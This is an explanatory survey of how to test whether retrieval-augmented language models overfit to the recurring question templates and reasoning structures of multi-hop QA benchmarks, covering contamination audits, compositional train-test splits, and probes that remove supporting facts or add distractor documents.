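# Whether retrieval-augmented language models overfit to the reasoning patterns of their benchmarks, and how to test for it

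## What retrieval-augmented systems are tested on, and what overfitting to a pattern means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions with the help of documents retrieved from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files. Without these documents, the model has only what it learned in training, which has gaps and stops at some date. Researchers compare RAG systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many of the most widely used benchmarks consist of multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, usually from different documents.

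Questions within one benchmark tend to resemble each other. Some repeat the same wording with different names, and others repeat the same arrangement of facts in different words. A system trained on these patterns may score higher because of that training, and do worse on questions that don't follow them. Testing for this is difficult, partly because at least two other things inflate the same scores.

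### From question to answer

*Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides RAG into three stages. Retrieval fetches passages, integration removes duplicates and ranks the rest, and generation produces the answer.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example question "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A basic RAG system sends the whole question to a retriever, a program that ranks passages by how well they match a query, and gets back passages about Radiohead. The model can answer 7 October 1968 if one of those passages gives Thom Yorke's date of birth, or if the retriever also returns Yorke's own article. Otherwise it has his name but not the date, and the design allows no second search. Yorke's article is hard to retrieve because the question does not name him. He is the "bridge entity", the link between the Radiohead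 document and his own.

A search agent avoids this problem by letting the model decide what to search for over several rounds. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a much-copied example. The model writes its reasoning and then a query between two markers. Software detects the markers, runs the search and inserts the results into the text, and the model continues writing from there. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its limit on actions. For the Radiohead question, such an agent would look up the band's singer, find the name Thom Yorke, search for his birth date and answer.

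Jin and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, not on the steps that led to it. A search routine that works only for the kinds of question in the training set therefore receives the same reward as one that works for all kinds.

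### How the standard tests came about

HotpotQA is the oldest of the four benchmarks that matter most here. To create its bridge questions, Yang and colleagues mapped the hyperlinks between the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, picked pairs of linked articles, and paid crowd workers to write questions that needed both. For comparison questions, the workers saw two items from a list of similar things and wrote a question comparing them. The procedure called for about three bridge questions to each comparison question, and the final dataset has 112,779 questions. The wording varies because the workers wrote freely, but the procedure limits the structure. When Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand, 42 required identifying a bridge entity to find a second fact, and 27 compared two entities. Another 15 asked for the one entity with several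 stated properties, and six needed only a single paragraph.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, left much less to free writing. They built 2WikiMultihopQA by filling question templates from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Its 192,606 questions fall into four types:

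- Compositional questions (86,979) follow two relations in a row, as in asking for the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*.
- Comparison questions (57,989) set two entities side by side, for example by birth date.
- Bridge-comparison questions (40,160) find a bridge entity on each side before comparing.
- Inference questions (7,478) compress two relations into one word. To name Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather, a system must look for his mother and then her father. Ho and colleagues used 28 such rules.

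All 40,160 bridge-comparison questions come from only 62 templates, an average of about 650 questions per template. Every question concerns the birth, death or citizenship of a film's director or producer.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions in five existing datasets, joining two whenever the answer to the first was an entity mentioned in the second. They then hid the linking name and discarded pairs in which a trained model could still answer the second question. They combined the remaining pairs into questions of two to four hops, in six shapes, and crowd workers rewrote each combination as one readable question. The main version has 24,814 questions. No single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training set appears in the test set. Trivedi and colleagues did not separate the structures, however, so both sets contain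 two-, three- and four-hop questions. The shapes are also very unevenly distributed. In a sample of 512 three-hop training questions, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) counts 437 with the same shape.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests search agents on the open web with 1,266 questions. *LakeQA* (2026) reports that annotators wrote each question by starting from a known answer and adding conditions until only that answer fitted. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that strong models of the time failed to find it. If another person could find it within ten minutes, the annotators made the question harder. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) later matched 830 of the questions to a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, so that every system searches the same material. The search agent in *CORE* (November 2026)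 is tested on three benchmarks descended from BrowseComp.

A question's reasoning structure is the arrangement of facts and links that leads to its answer. It can be drawn as a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as the arrows between them. The BrowseComp example below is paraphrased from *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025).

| Benchmark | Example question | Reasoning structure |
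|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for? | tournament → Buddy Hield → Sacramento Kings |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | La La Land → Damien Chazelle → 1985; Tenet → Christopher Nolan → 1970; compare the dates → Tenet |
| MuSiQue | What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | Billy Giles → Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling |
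| BrowseComp | Which short-lived 1990s TV series had in its cast a Tennessee native, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and the child of a long-serving law enforcement officer? | Tennessee → actor A; Caribbean → actor B; father's career → actor C; A, B and C → one series |

BrowseComp is by far the hardest of the four benchmarks, but its questions also follow a pattern, in which many clues point to one hidden entity. An agent could become very good at this type of question in particular.

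### Three causes of an inflated score

A HotpotQA question analyzed by Trivedi and colleagues can illustrate all three causes. It asks for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. A system is meant to get from the book to Kurt Vonnegut, then to *Slaughterhouse-Five*.

A model may answer a question from memory. Vonnegut is famous, and any large model's training data discusses his novels many times, so it can answer without documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge leakage in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. When they gave GPT-5 HotpotQA questions without documents, it answered half of them. The score then mostly reflects the model's memory rather than retrieval.

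The model may instead take a shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues noticed that the paragraphs supplied with this question mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. A model can therefore read the documents and pick out that novel while skipping the first hop, which is to establish who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Trivedi and colleagues also show why such a shortcut can improve a model's score. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *k* steps with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that jumps to the last step succeeds with some probability *r*, which does not shrink as the chain grows. With *p* at 0.8, a model that works through every step of a four-hop question succeeds at most about 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time scores higher.

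A system that does neither can still show pattern overfitting. For example, its developers might have trained it on thousands of questions that lead from a work to its creator and then to some further fact about the creator. It searches for the title, identifies the creator, searches for that person and reads off the answer. It still answers correctly when the book and author are invented, provided it has documents to match. But the routine may not work for a question about which of two books has the older author, or for one that describes the author through five scattered clues and names no book.

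Such a system can do the benchmark's task, and its score misleads only readers who take it as a measure of multi-hop reasoning in general. The example also shows why swapping the names, the usual fix for memorised answers, does not remove pattern overfitting.

Final answers alone are not enough to distinguish the three causes. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers with their written reasoning step by step. They found that DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions very accurately, but a much smaller share of its reasoning was fully correct.

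### Where the fitting can enter

Pretraining is the hardest route to inspect. Public benchmarks end up in training data, and Liu and colleagues argue that models gradually absorb them, which they call benchmark aging. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) raises the same concern about BrowseComp, whose questions and answers now appear in papers, leaderboards and logs. Models could memorize particular answers this way, and a model that reads thousands of questions built from a few dozen templates could also learn the templates.

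Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, is more direct. *STEPER* (2025) takes its training examples from the training sets of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and its test questions from the validation sets of the same benchmarks. This is normal practice, and it means the system meets few unfamiliar structures at test time. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on worked solutions to artificial puzzles raised scores on those puzzles but not on real benchmarks, whereas the gains from reinforcement learning on the same kind of material did carry over.

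Reinforcement learning can also lead to overfitting, because developers can build a benchmark's categories into the reward. *ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to run independent searches at the same time. It uses questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-fact questions, and includes HotpotQA's own labels in the reward. The agent earns a bonus for splitting a comparison question into parts and for leaving a bridge question whole. It loses points if it takes more than one round of searching on a comparison question, or fewer than two on a bridge question. This is a sensible way to save time, but it teaches the agent to sort questions into HotpotQA's two types.

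Zhao and colleagues also report gains on 2WikiMultihopQA, which they count as outside the training domain. Although its facts are new, its patterns are less so, because Ho and colleagues derived its comparison templates from HotpotQA's training questions.

Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark without training anything. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, wrote two prompts, found that one worked better on bridge questions and the other often worked better on comparison questions, and added a step that chooses the prompt by question type. With the larger of their two models, this raised accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 61.0% with the better single prompt to 66.4%. Some of that gain may be general, since real users ask comparison questions too. The MuSiQue pipeline in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) is harder to defend, because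 it reads the number of hops from each test question's identifier and plans that many steps, and users' questions don't come with that label.

### What would count as pattern overfitting

A system overfits to a pattern if it does better on a benchmark's recurring patterns than on new patterns of equal difficulty because it was trained or tuned on the recurring ones. A pattern can be a question template, a reasoning structure or both. Testing for this requires held-out patterns, which are absent from everything used to train or tune the system.

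Held-out questions from the same benchmark are not enough to detect pattern overfitting. Allabadi and colleagues split 120 BrowseComp questions into 60 for development and 60 for testing. Their improved agent solved 20% of the development questions and 10% of the test questions. That difference is only six questions, so it might reflect ordinary overfitting or chance. It doesn't show whether the agent overfit to a pattern, and equal scores wouldn't have either, because both halves share BrowseComp's backward construction.

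The definition requires both that the new questions be equally difficult and that the system do worse because it trained on the old patterns. A low score on a new test establishes neither, since the new structures may be harder. Liu and colleagues treat difficulty as a result of the reasoning graph (the number of hops and how they depend on each other) and report that altering the graph changes accuracy in predictable ways. A system that never trained on the old patterns would also do worse on the altered questions, so showing overfitting requires a larger drop than in a comparable system without that training.

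The new documents may also be harder to find. Chen and colleagues kept their questions and document collection fixed and changed only the retriever, and GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1%. The effect of retrieval also depends on the structure of the question. In the original HotpotQA experiments, Yang and colleagues first gave the system ten paragraphs that included the right two, then made it find its own. Its score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions, which usually name both entities. The system did worse on bridge questions mostly because it had not found the documents, which someone who saw only the scores from the second test (30 and 51) could mistake for an inability to do the reasoning.

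Zarrinkia and colleagues guard against this mistake by checking whether the retrieved text contains the correct answer. It did in 73% to 84% of the errors, and they count those errors as failures of reasoning. The check is rough, since the text can contain the answer but lack a fact needed to reach it.

The tests can also be faulty. Ho and colleagues inspected 100 of their own training examples and found eight in which the Wikipedia text did not support the Wikidata fact. Yadav and colleagues, working with HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, discarded a quarter of the 1,440 model outputs they had annotated because the supplied documents did not contain the answer. Fewer people have checked a new test for such faults, which lower the score of every system evaluated on it.

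## Auditing a benchmark for repeated patterns and overlap with training data

To test a system on held-out patterns, an evaluator has to know which patterns the benchmark contains and which of them appeared in the system's training data. An audit can establish both without new test material. The evaluator removes the names from each question to get a template, identifies the question's reasoning structure, counts how often each template and structure occurs, and searches the training data for them. The evaluator then reports separate scores for seen and unseen patterns instead of a single benchmark score.

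### Counting templates and structures

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, made templates from ordinary English questions. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to Wikipedia articles, to find the names, and replaced each one with a blank. They also merged prepositions and reduced words to their stems. "Who plays the doctor in Sons of Anarchy?" then has the template "who plays [entity] in [entity]", as does the same question about a character in another series. The linker sometimes misses a name, as it did with the song title in "Who sings every light in the house is on?", which leaves a template that looks unique when it isn't.

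Counting templates alone would miss questions that require the same reasoning but are worded differently, so the audit also needs each question's reasoning structure. Some benchmarks supply this, such as 2WikiMultihopQA with its Wikidata triples and MuSiQue with its six graph shapes. For the rest, a person or a language model has to draw the graph. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which generates questions for training agents on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), labels each question's graph by its isomorphism type. Two graphs have the same type if renaming the nodes turns one into the other. Its 6,588 questions fall into nine types, and the most common, in which three separate clues point to one answer, accounts for 18%.

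Other collections are much more lopsided. *GraphWalker* (2026) trains an agent on 15,000 synthetic questions with five structures, two of which make up over 70% of the set. As evidence of diversity, it presents a plot in which the questions spread widely by meaning. But such a plot probably reflects topics more than structures, since a thousand three-step chains about different subjects would also look diverse. Average graph size can't replace a count of structures either. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) extracts reasoning graphs from its own questions and from earlier search benchmarks, and reports that its Chinese questions average 8.07 nodes, against 6.63 and 4.63 in two other benchmarks. That suggests harder questions, but a benchmark of large graphs can still repeat one structure.

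*GRS-QA* (2024) sorts 90,436 HotpotQA questions into only two structures, bridge (81%) and comparison (19%), with the same proportions in the training, validation and test portions. At this level of description, the test questions have no structures that are absent from the training questions.

Two 2025 papers, each introducing a benchmark called GraphRAG-Bench, criticize the standard benchmarks for covering too few kinds of question. Both concern GraphRAG, in which the system organizes documents into a graph, usually of entities and relations, and retrieves from it. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions from existing benchmarks into four levels: fact retrieval, complex reasoning, summarizing and creative writing. It classifies 78.2% of HotpotQA as fact retrieval and 97% of UltraDomain, a set based on textbooks, as summarizing. It classifies none of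 MultiHop-RAG, which was built from news articles, as fact retrieval.

Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG-Bench*, similarly criticize HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue for consisting of factual questions with short answers and mostly shallow reasoning, but they give no counts. Their own 1,018 questions come in five answer formats, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, but a multiple-choice question can have the same reasoning structure as an open one. Both papers make a fair case that the usual benchmarks are narrow, but neither counts templates or structures, so an evaluator can't use them to decide which patterns to hold out.

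These counts all describe the reasoning that the question writers intended. *REALHOP* (2026) reports that models can still answer some multi-hop questions when the evidence for one of the steps is missing, so a system may not rely on the annotated structure.

### Matching against the training data

Matching a benchmark to training data is easiest for search agents whose developers name their training sets. *O²-Searcher* (2025), for example, lists Natural Questions and HotpotQA as in-domain and five other datasets, including 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, as out-of-domain. These labels apply to whole datasets. An audit by pattern would count some out-of-domain questions as seen, since the comparison templates in 2WikiMultihopQA come from HotpotQA.

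Developers often check their training data for copies of test questions, but this check can miss questions that share a template. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) compares three training sets with 2,586 test questions and finds no near-duplicates. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number that occur in either, with thresholds of 0.70 and 0.80. If the items are single words, "Who is the spouse of the director of La La Land?" and "Who is the spouse of the director of Tenet?" share six distinct words out of nine, which gives 0.67. That is below both thresholds, so the check would not flag the pair even though the template is identical.

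*SciResearcher* (2026) also looks at similarity of meaning, shared biomedical terms and the mix of topics. These checks are a reasonable way to detect copied questions, but they would not reveal reasoning structures shared by the training and test questions.

A more thorough search is possible when the training data is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are training items worded differently from a test item but with the same logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together), took the nearest matches for each test item, and had a language model judge whether each was a real duplicate.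 Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one duplicate. They also tested the filters that AI developers normally use to remove test questions from training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not trained on, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this is weak evidence because the model was close to guessing there before fine-tuning. None of these experiments involve retrieval, but they show that a model can improve on unseen questions by training on closely related ones, and that the filters meant to prevent this mostly fail. A RAG audit could use the same method on questions with the names removed, so that shared topics don't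 dominate the matches.

None of this works for commercial models, whose makers keep the training data secret. Even an agent with published fine-tuning data usually starts from a model whose pretraining data outsiders can't search. A search of the known data can therefore show that the system was trained on a pattern, but it can't rule that out, because the pattern may be in data the evaluator couldn't check.

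### Scores on seen and unseen questions

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) is an early audit of repeated questions and answers. It covers Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, three sets of mostly simple factual questions that come without documents. Roughly 60% to 70% of the test answers also occurred as answers in the training set. To find repeated questions, annotators compared 1,000 test questions per dataset with training questions that had similar answers. About 30% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set with the same answer, and in a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

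Scores were much higher on repeated questions. On Natural Questions, the original RAG system correctly answered 70.7% of repeated questions, 34.9% of new questions whose answers appeared in the training data, and 24.8% of new questions whose answers were also new. A program that copied the answer to the most similar training question scored between 22% and 27% overall, depending on how it measured similarity.

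This effect comes from memorized answers rather than patterns, but auditors still have to remove the repeated questions before testing for patterns. Otherwise, those questions all fall into the "seen" group and inflate its score.

Liu, Lewis and colleagues took the same three datasets and asked what makes the remaining questions hard. They broke each question into parts: the question word, the verb, the names, and any other phrases. Writing S(q) for the set of parts in question q, they defined three categories:

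- Training overlap: some training question q′ contains all the parts, so S(q) ⊆ S(q′). Annotators kept only real paraphrases.
- New composition: every part occurs somewhere in the training questions, but no single training question contains them all.
- New entity: the question contains a name that no training question mentions.

Software proposed a category for each question, and four expert annotators checked the category by comparing the question with the most similar training questions. About 70% of the test questions examined in Natural Questions and TriviaQA were given a final category, as were 81% in WebQuestions.

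They then compared six systems, including the original RAG system. FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) reads many retrieved passages together, and the DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval) reader copies its answer from the best one. RePAQ searches 65 million automatically generated question-answer pairs instead of documents. T5 and BART answer without retrieving anything. The table gives each system's percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions.

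| System | All questions | Training overlap | New composition | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 44.5 | 75.8 | 30.4 | 37.7 |
| FiD | 53.1 | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 71.3 | 25.9 | 33.8 |
| RePAQ | 47.3 | 78.6 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 36.6 | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 26.5 | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

On new compositions, RAG, FiD and DPR scored an average of 14.2 points below their overall results, compared with 6.5 points below on new entities. On TriviaQA, the drops were 10.2 and 3.1 points respectively. WebQuestions was the exception, with the two systems tested dropping about 12 points in both categories. Liu, Lewis and colleagues attribute this to its small training set, which makes even common names count as new. As expected, T5 and BART did worst on new entities because they cannot look anything up.

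Most of the 14-point drop may be due to something other than pattern overfitting. "What is the most popular religion in Sweden" counts as a new composition even though the training set contains the same question about Ukraine, so only the template's pairing with Sweden is new.

New compositions also tend to involve names that are common in the training set, and accuracy fell as the names became more common. Many of these names were countries, for which the retriever returns many relevant passages containing plausible wrong answers. For example, one system was asked how many farmers there are in the USA and answered 2.2 million, which was the number of farms. Some of the questions are ambiguous. In a set that other researchers had annotated for ambiguity, half of the questions that mention "US" were ambiguous.

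The paper's analysis of templates is more relevant here. Liu, Lewis and colleagues grouped the Natural Questions test questions by how often their template occurred in the training set, and FiD did better on the more frequent templates. They estimate that its overall score would rise by about 11 points if it answered all templates equally well. To exclude retrieval failures from this comparison, they used only questions for which at least one retrieved passage contained the correct answer.

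That precaution is imperfect. For "Who played Mary in Christmas with the Kranks?", the retriever found a passage placing Felicity Huffman in the film, but no passage mentioned Mary, so the system couldn't have worked out the answer from the text. Frequent templates may also be easier than rare ones. Questions about who sang a song are common in Natural Questions, and they would probably be easy even for a system that had never trained on them. Pattern overfitting would produce the correlation, but the correlation doesn't establish overfitting without such a system for comparison.

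Unfamiliar names seem to matter less. In 100 questions, Liu, Lewis and colleagues replaced the unfamiliar name with one from the training set, in both the question and the passages. FiD gave the same answer 73% of the time, and some of the changed answers came from faulty replacements.

### Splitting a dataset by its combinations

An evaluator who can retrain the system can choose which patterns to hold out before training, instead of sorting the test questions afterwards. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to do this so that the test questions contain familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations. It calls the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. For example, a system might be trained on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then tested on "Who produced Inception?"

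Atoms should be about equally frequent in training and test, and compounds as different as possible. To measure this, they use the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two distributions P (training) and Q (test):

C<sub>α</sub>(P, Q) = Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup> q<sub>k</sub><sup>1−α</sup>

Here p<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub> are the shares of item k in training and test. The coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no items, and the divergence is 1 − C<sub>α</sub>. For atoms, α is 0.5, which weights training and test equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs.

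A toy dataset with four templates shows how this works:

- A: Who is the spouse of the director of [film]?
- B: Where was the director of [film] born?
- C: Who is the spouse of the author of [book]?
- D: Where was the author of [book] born?

The atoms are the four relations (director, author, spouse, birthplace), and each template counts as one compound.

| Split | Training shares of A, B, C, D | Test shares of A, B, C, D | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
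|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Films, then books | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| New combinations | 50%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 0%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 0 | 1 |
| New combinations with leaks | 45%, 5%, 5%, 45% | 5%, 45%, 45%, 5% | 0 | 0.15 |

Training on films and testing on books holds out two templates, but a low score could mean the system never learned to look up authors. The "new combinations" split rules out that explanation because its training questions use all four relations equally often.

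In the last row, a few examples of each test template have leaked into the training data. With α at 0.1, templates A and D each contribute 0.45<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.05<sup>0.9</sup> ≈ 0.062 to the coefficient, and B and C each contribute 0.05<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.45<sup>0.9</sup> ≈ 0.361. The sum is 0.847, so the divergence is only 0.15. With α at 0.5 it would be 0.40. At the lower α, a template that makes up 5% of the training data counts as largely familiar, which seems right for a model that trains on tens of thousands of questions.

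Keysers and colleagues applied the method to CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), 239,357 questions they generated from grammar rules. The atoms are the individual rules, and the compounds are combinations of rules. They gave less weight to combinations that nearly always appear inside the same larger one, to avoid counting them twice. An algorithm built each split by adding one question at a time to the training or test set so that both divergences stayed as close as possible to their targets. The splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of 0.02.

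Three neural networks learned to translate the questions into database queries. They got 97% to 99% right with a random split and 15% to 19% right with the high-divergence splits. The task involves no retrieval, and the networks had no pretraining, so these results are weak evidence of how far a current RAG system's accuracy would fall. The finding that a random split can hide failure on most new combinations still applies.

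Holding out whole templates does not ensure that the smaller combinations inside them are new. Keysers and colleagues tried a split in which no test template occurred in training, but its compound divergence was only 0.005 because almost all the smaller combinations were familiar. They also advise against tuning a system's settings on validation questions with the same held-out combinations as the test, since this leaks information about the test.

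Most RAG benchmarks have no grammar rules to count, so evaluators need a simpler way to check for repeated patterns. *Beyond I.I.D* (2020) introduces GrailQA, a set of questions about a knowledge graph, and groups its 13,231 test questions by how their database queries compare with those in the training set. Half concern subject areas absent from training, a quarter use relations seen in training but in a new query form, and a quarter resemble the training questions.

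Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, turned this idea into a short algorithm for any dataset that comes with queries. It reduces each question to the set of relations, classes and operations in its query. The question is classified as seen if the same set occurs in training, as a new combination if the set is new but all its elements are known, and as containing a new element if at least one is not. Most of the 25 datasets they examined could not test new combinations, and they offer a method for re-splitting the existing questions to make this possible.

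The algorithm ignores how the elements connect. It treats "Who is the spouse of the director of Tenet?" and "Which film did Emma Thomas's spouse direct?" as one pattern because they use the same two relations, although the questions follow those relations in opposite directions. An audit of reasoning structures has to compare the questions' graphs.

### How coarsely to describe a pattern

Whether a pattern counts as seen depends on how much detail its description includes. Removing only the names from CFQ's questions leaves 239,357 patterns, one for every question, so no pattern repeats. Removing the verbs and other specifics as well leaves 49,320. *GRS-QA* counts two structures in HotpotQA, but Yang and colleagues distinguished at least four kinds of reasoning among its questions. Xiang and colleagues classified more than three quarters of the questions as plain fact retrieval.

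If the audit describes reasoning patterns in very fine detail, almost every test question counts as unseen, and the audit can't separate new patterns from familiar ones with a word changed. A very coarse description makes every question count as seen, which leaves no unseen questions for comparison. Some properties of a question may also need finer categories than others to show where a system fails. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) suggests this after varying the complexity, answer type and wording of 5,872 synthetic questions, though it tests only one combination of retriever and model.

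A sensible compromise is to report scores at two or three levels of detail, such as exact template, sequence of relations and graph shape. The evaluator should choose these levels before seeing any scores, because with enough ways to separate seen from unseen patterns, one will probably produce a score gap by chance.

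## Checking whether the questions require the reasoning they were written for

An audit classifies questions by the reasoning their writers intended, but a system may be able to answer without some of that reasoning. If one document is enough to answer a question, a correct answer isn't evidence of multi-hop reasoning, whether the pattern is seen or unseen. An evaluator should therefore find these questions before comparing scores on seen and unseen patterns.

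If shortcuts are more common in the seen questions than in the unseen ones, they alone can produce a gap in scores. Suppose a system answers every question that has a shortcut and half of those that don't. If 40% of the seen questions have a shortcut but only 10% of the unseen ones do, it will score 70% on the seen questions and 55% on the unseen ones. That looks like pattern overfitting, although the system reasons equally well on both. If the unseen questions had more shortcuts, they could hide real overfitting.

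### Removing one supporting fact at a time

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, devised a check that later researchers have often reused. It detects disconnected reasoning (DiRe), in which a model reaches the answer without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another. The DiRe probe requires a question, a set of documents, and labels showing which of them support the answer. With two supporting facts, it works as follows:

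1. Remove the first supporting fact, leave all the other documents in place, and have the model answer the question.
2. Put the first fact back, remove the second, and have the model answer again.
3. Keep the answer in which the model had more confidence.
4. If that answer is correct, count the question as answerable by disconnected reasoning.

The model never sees both facts at once, so it can't have joined them from the documents.

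Their example question asks which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One document dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. When the Cold War document is missing, the model can still answer India, because no other document mentions a country becoming independent. When the India document is missing, the model can only guess, presumably with low confidence. The probe keeps India as the answer and counts the question as answerable without joining the facts. If another document said that Ghana became independent in 1957, the model would need to know when the Cold War started to choose between the two countries.

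Questions with more supporting facts need more runs, because a model might join two of three facts and skip the third. The probe tries every way of dividing the facts into two groups, which is 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 divisions for *n* facts, or seven for a four-hop question. One successful division is enough for the question to count, so the model has more chances to guess correctly when there are more facts.

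Trivedi and colleagues measure how much of a model's score could come from disconnected reasoning by taking the lower of its original score and its probe score on each question, then averaging these. They attribute the rest of the original score to multi-fact reasoning. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Only 17.5 of those points came from multi-fact reasoning, about the same as for a much simpler model. Most of XLNet's apparent improvement over that model was in disconnected reasoning.

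The other 54 points are an upper estimate of how much XLNet relied on shortcuts, because it may still have joined the facts when it had both, even on questions it could answer from partial evidence. The estimate varies with training. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) trained XLNet again and measured 50.3 points on the probe out of a full score of 76.2.

Guessing also raises probe scores, especially on comparison questions. For example, the question "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" includes both possible answers, so a model that knows neither birth date should be right about half the time. An evaluator can allow for this by reporting probe results separately for each question type.

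### Testing whether the model notices missing evidence

In the Cold War example, a model that takes the shortcut would give the same answer with or without the Cold War document. Trivedi and colleagues used this idea to turn each HotpotQA question into three tests. Two of the tests each omit one of the two supporting paragraphs. The third keeps both and omits an irrelevant paragraph, so that all three are equally long. In each test, the model has to decide whether the paragraphs are sufficient to answer the question, and answer it if they are. A model that misjudges sufficiency in any of the three tests scores zero for the whole group, so it can't succeed by always making the same decision.

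This transformation reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They trained XLNet directly on the probe to measure how well it could do by disconnected reasoning alone. It scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the transformed ones. The test would be unfair if the remaining paragraphs often contained the missing fact, but human annotators checked 115 of them and found only two that could replace a supporting paragraph.

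### Adding documents that make the shortcut fail

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, added misleading documents instead of removing useful ones. They had found that 26 of the 50 HotpotQA bridge questions they examined could be answered by matching a few words of the question to a single sentence. One question asks where the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. A reader is meant to identify the company as Tata Consultancy Services and then find that it is based in Mumbai, but only one of the supplied documents mentions a headquarters, so the first step is unnecessary.

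To block this shortcut, they copied the document that contains the answer and changed Mumbai to Delhi. They also replaced the company's name with an unrelated title, "Valencia Street Circuit", so that the copy didn't contradict the original. A model that looks only for a headquarters now finds two cities, and the model they tested changed its answer from Mumbai to Delhi. Since a model could identify the fake document by a title that appears nowhere else, they also added a real document with the same title. They replaced irrelevant documents with the new ones to keep the total unchanged.

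Adding up to four fake documents for each document containing the answer reduced the share of questions a standard model of the time answered exactly correctly from 42.3% to 26.7%. In 96.3% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the new answer came at least partly from a fake document. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered questions by hand and found no fake documents that contradicted the correct answer. Some of the drop may still reflect added difficulty, since even a model that follows the full chain of reasoning has to reject several near-copies of the right document.

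Training on such documents raised the score on the altered questions to 37.7%. But the same procedure produced the training and test documents, so the model may partly have learned to recognize documents made that way. It scored lower, at 34.1%, with eight fake documents instead of four. To test whether a system has stopped using shortcuts, an evaluator should make the test documents in a different way from the training documents.

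Adding fake documents can't make a question multi-hop if one real document fully answers it. For "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?", a single document says that *The Babadook* was Kent's debut and names its producers. The only remedy is to drop such questions or stop counting them as multi-hop.

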